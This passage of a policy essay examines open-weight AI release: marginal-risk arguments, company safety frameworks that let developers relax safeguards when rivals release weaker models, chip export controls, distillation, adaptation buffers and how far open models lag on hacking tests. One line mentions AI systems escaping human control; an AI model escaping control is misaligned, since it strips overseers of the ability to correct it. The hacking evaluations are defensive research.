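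The most natural reply within Kapoor and colleagues' procedure is to count, in its fifth step, the defences that society adds between releases. If each release raises the risk by 10 percent and new defences then remove 5 percent, the risk after ten releases is (1.1 × 0.95)¹⁰, or about 1.55 times its starting level. Defences would have to remove about 9 percent after each release to keep the risk constant. This calculation is sound, provided assessors count only defences that people have already put in place.

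### Safety frameworks that allow for rivals

AI companies face a similar problem when they decide how well to protect their models. Williams and colleagues looked at thirteen published safety frameworks in October 2025 and found that at least six, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, referred to marginal risk relative to competitors. In the clearest cases, the framework allowed a company to relax its safeguards if a rival released a comparable model with weaker ones.

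OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets four conditions for the adjustment. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the situation has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. In August 2026, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that a revision was under way. In *Path to Astra*, on September 1, OpenAI still applied the framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement.

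Anthropic has changed its wording more. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's 2023 policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place, except in extreme emergencies. By May 2025 the policy stated that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk.

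The version in force since July 8, 2026 no longer contains that clause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals, such as maintaining its current protections against chemical and biological misuse, from industry-wide recommendations that it will not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. If Anthropic finds that industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with rivals, it must explain the comparison in its risk report. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve.

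Under the new policy, comparison with rivals can also make Anthropic more cautious. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone will soon have a model able to automate AI research, it must delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. Critics still see the policy as a retreat, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) includes a recommendation that Anthropic reverse its "walk-back on pause commitments".

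Under such clauses, a strong open-weight model almost always counts as a rival with weaker protection, because users can strip its safeguards. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allowed lower security for a model whose capabilities did not differ meaningfully from those of less protected public models. This makes sense when the concern is theft, because few people would steal weights when they could download an equivalent.

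Judging a release by what it adds makes less sense for misuse. Williams and colleagues point out that relaxing safeguards adds misuse risk unless bad actors know about the rival model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both together. Someone who would never manage to set up an open model might well use a popular hosted one. Accidents also increase with the number of people exposed. If one chatbot gives dangerous health advice, a second one that does the same harms additional users.

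Meta's framework used a strict version of this view, in which a model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. If two models could each make the scenario possible, neither would reach the threshold. Williams and colleagues compare the problem to a worker who develops cancer after exposure at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's owner can argue that its mine made no difference, but some courts hold all the owners liable.

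## The view that chips still limit what released weights can do

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it is too late to argue about whether it should have. Compute controls might still matter, though, and people who think they do distinguish three things that a rule on chips could affect:

- whether a capability exists in public
- how widely people use it
- how soon the next level of capability becomes public

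People who hold this view concede that no chip rule can make a published capability private again, but they defend controls as a way to limit use and to slow the arrival of the next model. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints, meaning stages of production or supply that everyone has to pass through and that few companies control.

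Governments can easily choose a bad control. Khawam explains that Anthropic disabled Mythos and Fable for all its customers in June 2026, not only the foreign ones, because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. The license order that led to the shutdown did not restrict the weights that foreigners could already download.

### What compute governance was meant to do

Sastry, Heim and colleagues made the best-known case for governing AI through hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms for four reasons: training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, which are hard to hide; suppliers can refuse to sell them; officials can count them; and only a few companies design and manufacture them. A government could use these properties to see who is developing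 advanced AI, steer computing power towards some uses and away from others, and enforce rules.

The paper also acknowledged that compute controls have limits and risks. Algorithms and chips keep improving, so a given capability needs less hardware every year, and some specialized models could be dangerous without needing much computing. Badly designed controls could also invade privacy or concentrate power.

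A published file has none of the four properties. The chips that run it or train its successor have them only when the job takes a lot of chips, because nobody will notice a dozen in a rented rack. So whether controls help after a release depends mostly on how much computing power the activity needs.

### How widely people use a model

Chips limit how much a model can be used. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reported that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, stopped accepting new subscriptions to Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand had exceeded its computing power. But one company's shortage limits use worldwide only until the weights are public, after which any provider with spare chips can serve the customers the developer turns away.

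The harms that worry people also differ greatly in how much compute they require. The 400-billion-weight model from the opening section needs about 8 × 10¹¹ operations per token. Assuming an H100 does 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about a third of its rated speed, a fraud gang that wants a million conversations of 10,000 tokens each would need roughly ten H100s for a month. Someone who wants 10,000 software agents, each reading and writing 10 million tokens a day, would need about 3,100 H100s for as long as the agents run. A cloud provider that checks its customers would probably notice the agents but could easily miss the gang.

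Limits on scale work best against companies, governments and very large criminal operations. They give little protection against a person who needs one good answer about a pathogen, and less protection against mass fraud than one might expect.

Existing rules target training. The US rule of November 2026 adds up computing power only within one data center or a linked group, so a Chinese company could rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators. That arrangement is tolerable for running a model, because each copy works alone, but poor for training one, because the chips in a training run constantly exchange results.

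*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the think tank Chatham House, proposes supplementing limits on training with controls on which queries people can run and at what scale, and with checks on who can access frontier systems through the cloud. Only a host can restrict queries, so the cloud checks are the part that might help with downloaded weights.

### How soon the next level arrives

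The argument that chip controls can slow the next open model is stronger. Training a model more capable than those already public usually takes a large cluster of chips in one place. If controls keep such clusters from developers who publish their weights, the capabilities available to everyone improve more slowly.

Until recently, US export controls did not cover computing power sold through the cloud. The Bureau of Industry and Security took this position in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced Nvidia chip could therefore legally rent one in Malaysia. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for developing the open-weight model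 Kimi K3.

The rule that took effect on November 19 closes much of this loophole. It requires chip suppliers to get a license if they know that a data center will exceed the threshold for Chinese customers. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also covers later changes of use, so an operator cannot import chips for local customers and then hand them to a Chinese tenant without a license.

A separate provision requires licenses for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import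 restrictions or new license rules.

The best available evidence that losing access to overseas computing power could slow open-weight developers concerns Moonshot. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says the company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. Kimi K4 would then arrive around the middle of 2027.

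This forecast depends on a condition that may not be met. Data centers that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license, so the rule has had little effect so far. Moonshot is also looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Still, the estimate comes from inside a company that publishes some of the best open weights and has practical reasons to get it right.

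A simple model shows what sort of delay to expect. Call a developer's chips multiplied by the efficiency of its methods its effective compute. If this grows r-fold each year, and controls permanently divide the number of chips by k, the developer reaches any given level later by

delay in years = ln k / ln r.

| Growth in effective compute | Loses half its chips | Loses nine-tenths of its chips |
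|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 7.6 months | 25 months |
| 10-fold a year | 3.6 months | 12 months |

The growth rates are illustrative. In the table, even severe cuts delay a capability without preventing it, and the delay is shorter when methods improve quickly. A single cut also delays every later model by the same amount, after which releases resume their earlier pace. For Moonshot's interval to stay at a year, controls would have to keep slowing the growth of its chip supply.

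Chip controls can also delay one company for longer than they delay the public, because another developer may publish a comparable model first. Suppose Kimi K4 would have come out in January 2027 but slips to July. If another developer publishes an equally good model in March, the public capability floor reaches that level two months late instead of six. Controls delay the public more when they restrict every developer who might publish. The US rule does not, because American companies that publish weights can buy all the chips they can afford.

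### Ways around a chip shortage

Critics of chip controls point first to efficiency. Chatham House argues that better algorithms, model designs and ways of running models have weakened the link between chips and capability. Its main example is DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model at far lower cost than its US rivals, thanks to better memory management and synthetic training data. Z.ai offers a newer example. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion weights, in November 2026. It missed that date and instead released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion weights and says performs like models three or four times the size. (This need not mean a third or a quarter of the computation, since some designs pass each token through the same weights several times.)

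Efficiency shortens the delay that controls can cause, but whether this defeats their purpose depends on what they are meant to do. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that controls can no longer determine who leads in AI, though they "may buy time". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the government should abandon controls that miss their aims and impose serious unintended costs. Both objections carry weight if the aim is lasting American leadership. But a delay of a few months may still be worthwhile for controls meant only to make dangerous capabilities public later, provided people use the time well.

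Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is probably the more serious way around chip limits. The stronger model's developer has already run the experiments needed to make it answer well, so a model trained on those answers gets much of the benefit without repeating them. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, reports that Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, and that OpenAI accused users linked to Moonshot of trying to extract its models' reasoning. If each exchange with Claude held 2,000 tokens, the total would be 46 billion tokens, about 0.3 percent of the 15 trillion in the opening section's training run, and training on that much text takes few chips.

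The student still needs a capable base model, and someone has to use computing power to train one. Distillation also depends on access to the teacher. Sources told Reuters that better safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed Moonshot and were partly to blame for the delay to GLM-5.5. These safeguards work through accounts and servers, so they are not compute controls, but they suggest that restricting access to hosted models can also slow developers. The restrictions work poorly if only some companies adopt them. When OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became harder to copy, Moonshot turned to Google's and Meta's.

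This also makes the recent delays weak evidence for chip controls themselves. GLM-5.5 was already late before any existing provider had to stop serving Chinese customers, and distillation was at least part of the cause. The remote-access rule can't be fairly tested until well into 2027.

Open weights also make distillation harder to control, because a developer can train its own model on the outputs of a downloaded one without an account or monitoring. Each strong release therefore helps other developers catch up with the best open models. To go well beyond that level, they need either a stronger hosted model to distill from or a lot of computing power of their own, and controls can still limit access to both to some extent.

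Chinese chips are the slowest way around the controls, but they could eventually be the most important. Constantin reports that Z.ai has partly switched on a data center that runs on them. It is unclear whether these chips can replace Nvidia's for the largest training runs. The November rule is meant to limit their supply by tightening checks on foundries that make advanced chips for Chinese designers. Just Security, though doubtful about controls, grants that those on chipmaking equipment still impose real costs and delays.

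Chips are already being smuggled on a large scale. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be around a million H100s. Controls that leak this much are hard to call tight. Yet Moonshot went abroad to rent chips, which it would have had little reason to do if smuggled ones were plentiful and cheap.

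### Whether scarcity encourages open release

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, has suggested that chip controls could be partly self-defeating. A company that is short of chips cannot serve many paying customers, so it gives up less by publishing its weights. Others then run the model on their own hardware, and the company gains a reputation and a following that it could not have won through its own servers. If Ball is right, controls meant to restrain Chinese AI have pushed its developers towards publishing their weights, which cannot be undone.

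Moonshot's suspended subscriptions fit this explanation, but a developer may also release weights because it wants its model to become the one that others build on. Just Security reports that Chinese models account for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, and that Alibaba's Qwen models have more than 200,000 derivatives. Meta and OpenAI have published weights without facing any export limits on chips, so chip scarcity cannot be the only reason developers do so.

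The size of the effect depends on what a company would do without the controls. Suppose Chinese developers with ample chips would make ten strong models a year and publish half. If controls cut the number to five and lead the developers to publish all five, the public gets as many models as before, though perhaps weaker ones. If the developers would have published all ten anyway, the controls halve the supply. Moonshot and Z.ai already publish their flagship models, so a worse chip shortage can hardly make them more open, but it can still slow their next release. Ball's mechanism matters more for undecided companies. More chips might persuade some of them to offer their best models only as hosted services, but would also help them train better models.

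## The view that capability spreads anyway and the delay should serve defence

Chip controls can at best delay the next open model. Some people expect every dangerous capability to reach the public eventually, whatever governments do about chips or weights. They want to use the delay to make society harder to hurt.

In 2025 the policy researcher Helen Toner made this case in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Toner accepts that terrorists will try to misuse advanced AI and that one success could kill thousands or millions, but rejects the conclusion that governments must stop such models from spreading. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had proposed doing this by tracking advanced chips, locking down weights and building safeguards into models. Toner thinks a serious attempt to stop the spread indefinitely would be invasive and ineffective.

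Governments can watch the frontier by watching the largest computing clusters, because the best models of the day need them. But to stop novices from engineering smallpox, governments have to restrict a fixed level of capability, which gets cheaper to reach every year after someone first reaches it. Toner imagines a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin by guarding enrichment plants, but they would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that real nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and were enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium.

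### Why a fixed level of capability gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the mechanism. A developer turns money into computation at the going price of chips, then turns computation into performance with the best algorithms it has:

performance = f_a(f_h(i)),

where i is the money invested, f_h gives the number of operations it buys, and f_a gives the performance those operations yield. Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. Under the access effect, a given performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. Under the performance effect, a given budget buys better performance each year.

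Suppose a large company, a mid-sized developer and an individual each have a fixed budget. As efficiency improves, the large company reaches a new capability first, then the mid-sized developer, and eventually the individual. By then the large company is well past it. In practice the leaders' budgets also grow. *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, puts the growth in frontier training costs at 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a developer that spends $100 million on a training run today would spend about $15 billion on one in four years' time.

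If the cost of a given result falls threefold a year, matching a $100 million training run costs $33 million after one year, $11 million after two, $3.7 million after three and about $1.2 million after four. This assumed rate roughly matches two cases that Pilz and colleagues give. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly fourfold a year. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of that.

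The best current estimate is of a much faster decline. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess that the computation needed for a fixed capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Chip performance per dollar has also grown about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. Together, these trends cut the cost of reaching a fixed capability about 15-fold a year.

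| Yearly fall in cost | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (assumed) | $33 million | $11 million | $1.2 million |
| 15-fold (best estimate) | $6.7 million | $440,000 | $2,000 |

Combining the bottom of Epoch AI's range with cheaper chips gives almost exactly threefold, so the assumption is cautious. But the $2,000 figure is not a forecast, because the estimates rest on few models and disagree widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found yearly reductions from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, using a method it calls quite unreliable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is near the high end.

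There is also reason to expect the fall to slow. Earlier research estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, could account for a gain of less than 100-fold at small scales, because the most important improvements help large training runs more than small ones. The run needed for a fixed result shrinks as algorithms improve, so later savings will probably be smaller too.

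Much of the saving may come from better training data, including distillation, which trains a new model on an existing model's outputs. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities and took 3 percent of its computation to train. If nobody published strong weights, costs would probably fall more slowly because later developers would have fewer models to distil.

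Cheaper chips contribute less to the decline in cost than better algorithms do. If chip prices stayed fixed, a 100-fold fall in cost would take 2 years instead of 1.7 on the best estimate of algorithmic progress, or 6.6 years instead of 4.2 if algorithms improve only twofold a year. Denying developers chips altogether would delay them more than fixing the price would.

Once a training run costs about a million dollars, many organizations can afford it, and the capability becomes public if any one of them releases its weights. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 29 organizations had already trained models with more computation than GPT-3. If each of 29 developers had an independent 5 percent chance of releasing weights in a given year, the chance that at least one would is 77 percent, compared with 14 percent for three developers.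 So if today's leaders withheld every open release, they would delay public access to a capability but not prevent it. The value of withholding then depends on how long the delay lasts and how people use it.

### Using the adaptation buffer

Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer. It begins when people can see clearly what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI, and ends when that capability is widely available. Developers can lengthen the buffer by holding back dangerous capabilities for longer, and Toner is glad that they usually keep them private for months or years. Evaluators can also lengthen it by giving earlier warning, for instance by testing how much models help people make biological weapons.

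Suppose evaluators see a hacking capability coming four months before a hosted model has it, and an open-weight model matches the hosted model seven months later. Barry gives about that figure for the present lag on such tasks in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. There would then be 11 months between the warning and the open release. Delaying the release by six months would extend this to 17 months, and a warning six months earlier would do the same without restricting anybody.

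A longer buffer helps only if defensive work gets done during it. If a country needs 18 months to secure its water utilities and starts at once, an 11-month buffer leaves them exposed for seven months, and a 17-month buffer leaves them exposed for one. If it starts only when the weights come out, they are exposed for 18 months in both cases, and the longer buffer only delays that exposure by six months.

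Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to decide what the work should be. They divide the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes some initial harm, and wider damage follows. Controls on chips and weights act on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the other three, through what they call avoidance, defence and remedy. Against a terrorist attack on a power grid, for example:

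- Avoidance makes the attempt harder or riskier, through better detection of intruders and agreements between countries to prosecute them.
- Defence makes the attempt fail, for instance because the grid's operator has used AI to find and fix the flaws first.
- Remedy limits the damage, with backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid.

Most of these measures work just as well if the attacker has stolen a hosted model or has no AI at all. Society also has to keep revising them. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which people identify the risks, choose responses, carry them out, measure the results and start again. They recommend releasing frontier systems in stages to allow time for this.

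The performance effect helps defenders, because frontier developers can use their better models to find software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker public models. But Toner thinks adaptation must go well beyond using good AI to counter bad AI. In biology, examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for outbreaks, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing antivirals that work against many viruses. Toner is not a biosecurity expert and offers these only as a sketch of the scale of effort needed.

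### Whether the spread is inevitable

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments can still keep the option of restraining AI if they act early. They would ban training runs above a certain size, move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored data centers, and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that makes general AI training more efficient, and let rival states check that they were complying. People could keep using existing models, as long as none was catastrophically dangerous.

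According to Barnett, capabilities spread because governments let chips and research spread, and governments could choose not to. Several facts make this more plausible than it sounds. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centers, and only a small number of researchers can advance the frontier. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep mutual distrust.

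Barnett wants to restrict research because of the access effect. If algorithms keep improving, a single consumer graphics card might one day be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, which would make rules based on computing power useless. Barnett rates both algorithmic progress and the release of dangerous weights as "almost impossible" to reverse. Restrictions would therefore have to begin before the dangerous methods exist, and nobody knows how to recognize the last safe moment to start.

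Barnett and Toner disagree over whether governments can stop AI methods from improving. That looks much harder than counting missiles, because a better training method can fit in an email and, as Barnett acknowledges, a state that will not open its military data centers may not open its secret research programs either. For now, it is safer to plan for the spread Toner expects. But "inevitable" is too strong a word, because the spread depends on governments not agreeing to act, and a disaster could change their minds. Preparing for the spread does not rule out Barnett's early steps, such as tracking chips and requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities.

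### Harms that defence may not stop

Some attacks may be easier to carry out than to stop, however far ahead the defenders are. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even an excellent protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. They described the access effect, but they still think the spread of some biotechnology capabilities could be unacceptable, and want governments to prepare ways of restricting them in advance.

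One reply is that defenders can stop an attacker without having a better model, because a would-be poisoner or bioterrorist still needs materials and laboratory equipment that suppliers can refuse to sell. Better training algorithms do not directly weaken this control. But screening will miss some orders, and even a modest failure rate is too high for a weapon that could kill millions.

For harms of this kind, a delay is valuable even if nobody uses it to prepare. If a public capability brought a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year, postponing it for four years would avoid roughly a 4 percent chance of catastrophe. This is a good reason to withhold such a model for as long as possible, even if it is certain to spread eventually.

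Toner concedes that adaptation may fail, for instance if several threats arrive at once or someone finds a technique that suddenly makes already public models much better at hacking. Toner also does not apply the argument to AI systems that escape human control. Societies have long adapted to criminals with better tools, but they have never dealt with machines more capable than people.

### Whether anyone will do the work

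Bernardi and colleagues warn that adaptation may not happen even when some people know exactly what to do. Society took decades to act on the dangers of smoking, for example. Adaptation requires governments, companies and the public to share an understanding of the problem, and institutions to have money and technical skill. Some measures also require countries to cooperate. With AI, new dangers may also arrive faster than institutions can respond to the old ones.

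The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that the controls are part of the problem, because the effort to keep advanced models from bad actors may draw money and political attention away from upgrading computer systems. That is plausible, but a government that dropped its controls would not necessarily spend the savings on upgrading systems such as those of its water utilities.

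Toner answers that local governments, companies and individuals can each do part of the work of adaptation now, without a major feat of international coordination. This is an advantage over a treaty, although when responsibility is shared, each can easily leave its part undone. The work also continues after someone writes a fix. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates.

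### When the expectation of spread becomes an excuse

Even if a capability will spread anyway, publishing it early leaves defenders less time to prepare. *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, July 2026) noted that open-weight models were only a few months behind closed ones and that attackers could strip out their safeguards, then called for American labs to release open weights more aggressively. Those few months are the defenders' buffer, and a developer that publishes today what would otherwise have become public in seven months takes seven months away from them. If every developer publishes because it expects the capability to spread anyway, the lag shrinks and the capability spreads sooner than it had to.

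Toner criticizes opponents of controls who argue only that controls would be draconian and ineffective, because this does nothing about the attacks. Pilz and colleagues also advise developers not to speed up the spread of capabilities, and to share weights only with responsible researchers.

Saxe also argues that defenders outnumber attackers, own far more chips and can check software before they ship it, while a skilled team of attackers can already break into any organization it chooses. If defenders therefore gain more from a new model than attackers do, publishing it could help even if nobody else would ever release a comparable one.

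In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) revisited a similar claim after a wave of critical software flaws in October. Lambert had written that if Anthropic's Mythos had become an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks but not different kinds of attack. At the end of October, Lambert still largely believed this, but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. Whether Saxe and Lambert are right depends on how quickly defenders can use new models compared with attackers, which cannot be determined from estimates of falling training costs.

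## How far public models lag behind the frontier

How long defenders have to prepare depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones. Estimates from 2026 range from about two to ten months. Much of this variation comes from differences in what researchers tested and how they measured the lag.

### The lag in general capability

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged behind the best hosted models by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. It compared them using its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score estimated from many benchmarks. For each day in that period, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model to date and found the most recent date on which the best hosted model was not significantly better. The lag for that day is the time since that date.

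ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI needed a rule for "significantly better". It drew random samples from its benchmark results, with repeats allowed, and recalculated every model's score for each sample. An open-weight model counted as having plausibly caught up if it outscored the hosted model in at least 5 percent of the samples. This rule is generous to open-weight models. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

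Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, with a score of 151.6, shows the difference. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 on its release on November 18. If those two were the whole frontier, the stricter rule would put Kimi K2.6 five months behind, because hosted models passed its level on November 18. But the plausible ranges for Kimi K2.6 (148 to 159) and Gemini 3 Pro (151 to 161) mostly overlap. The 5 percent rule would therefore probably treat them as level and measure the lag only from the release of a clearly stronger hosted model.

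Measuring the gap in scores requires no such rule. Over the same days, the best hosted model led by an average of 8 ECI points (90 percent interval: 7 to 11), about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months, or about 7 points, since January 2023.

The newest measurement is from December 3, 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different combined score, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, and a simpler rule. For each open-weight model, it counted the days from when a publicly available hosted model first reached the same score to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American one, was 175 days behind on December 1.

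By December 3 the figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro had risen to 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a stronger open-weight release. The lag grows by one day each day until a stronger open-weight model comes out. Suppose each new leading open-weight model arrives two months behind the frontier and the next one follows three months later. The lag then climbs from two months to five, drops back to two, and averages three and a half. A release-day figure like Raschka's 64 days will therefore usually be shorter than a daily average for the same models.

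### The lag in hacking

General scores mix skills that matter for misuse with many that do not. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, published the most detailed comparison of hacking skills, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The paper used two kinds of test.

The first was a set of 70 tasks, each testing a specific skill such as finding a flaw, breaking a cipher or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more. Each model got five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released that February, at all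 four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second kind of test was a "cyber range", a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish without help. The range AISI describes simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, and finished level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hosted models for hacking.

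AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The longer lag on the range may mean that open-weight models have more trouble with long attacks than with single skills. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has few ranges and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The ranges also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. These omissions matter a lot for predicting real attacks but less for measuring the lag, since every model faced the same easy conditions.

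The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reached a similar result in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It judged the model to be four months behind in hacking, level with Opus 4.6, and six months behind in overall capability, level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

The six-to-seven-month lag that Barry reported in October comes from a version of the ECI built only from cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give scores of 160 for GLM-5.3, 157 for GPT-5.4 (March) and 162 for GPT-5.5 (April). They advise caution because some scores rest on only a few tests. GLM-5.3 had been out since August at the latest, so part of that lag built up after its release, and the figure does not necessarily mean that open-weight models had fallen further behind since AISI's report.

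All these figures are based on levels that open-weight models have already reached, so they cannot show how long those models will take to match today's frontier. AISI said that its result did not predict how soon open-weight models would repeat the jumps made in April by GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which were among the largest it had seen. In mid-October, nearly six months after GPT-5.5 came out, GLM-5.3 was still slightly below it on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, so the full lag for that level was not yet known.

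Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete attacks on its own, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as the first model able to do so. Anthropic sells hosted models, so it gains if people worry about open ones. Still, its finding is compatible with the index, because GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview and still be worse at it.

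### Public tests and private ones

Anyone can download the questions of a public benchmark, so a developer can train its model on similar questions or keep adjusting the model until its score rises. The score then overstates how well the model handles unfamiliar work. Developers of hosted models can do this too, but Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune more aggressively to public ones.

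Across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models in 2026 were about eight to ten months behind hosted models on the eight with private questions and four to six months behind on the nine with public questions. The lag is the time between the first hosted model passing a score threshold and the first open-weight model passing it. Thresholds are usually set at every 5 percent of a benchmark's score. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed them on January 20, 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Few benchmarks cover every important model, so the estimates also depend on judgments about whether an untested open-weight model would have passed a threshold earlier.

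CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the same pattern within a single evaluation. The figures are percentages:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing reported bugs (public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language (non-public) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate science questions (public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |

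GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software test and 36 points behind on the non-public one. The two tests involve different work, so secrecy may not fully explain the larger gap on the non-public test. But Z.ai had rated the model's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that no developer could have trained on.

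Another problem with the science row is that nearly every strong model now scores above 90 percent on GPQA Diamond, so the test can hardly separate them. Judged by that test alone, GLM-5.2 had caught up with Opus 4.8. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular era and that measuring all past models on one fixed set of benchmarks is a mistake.

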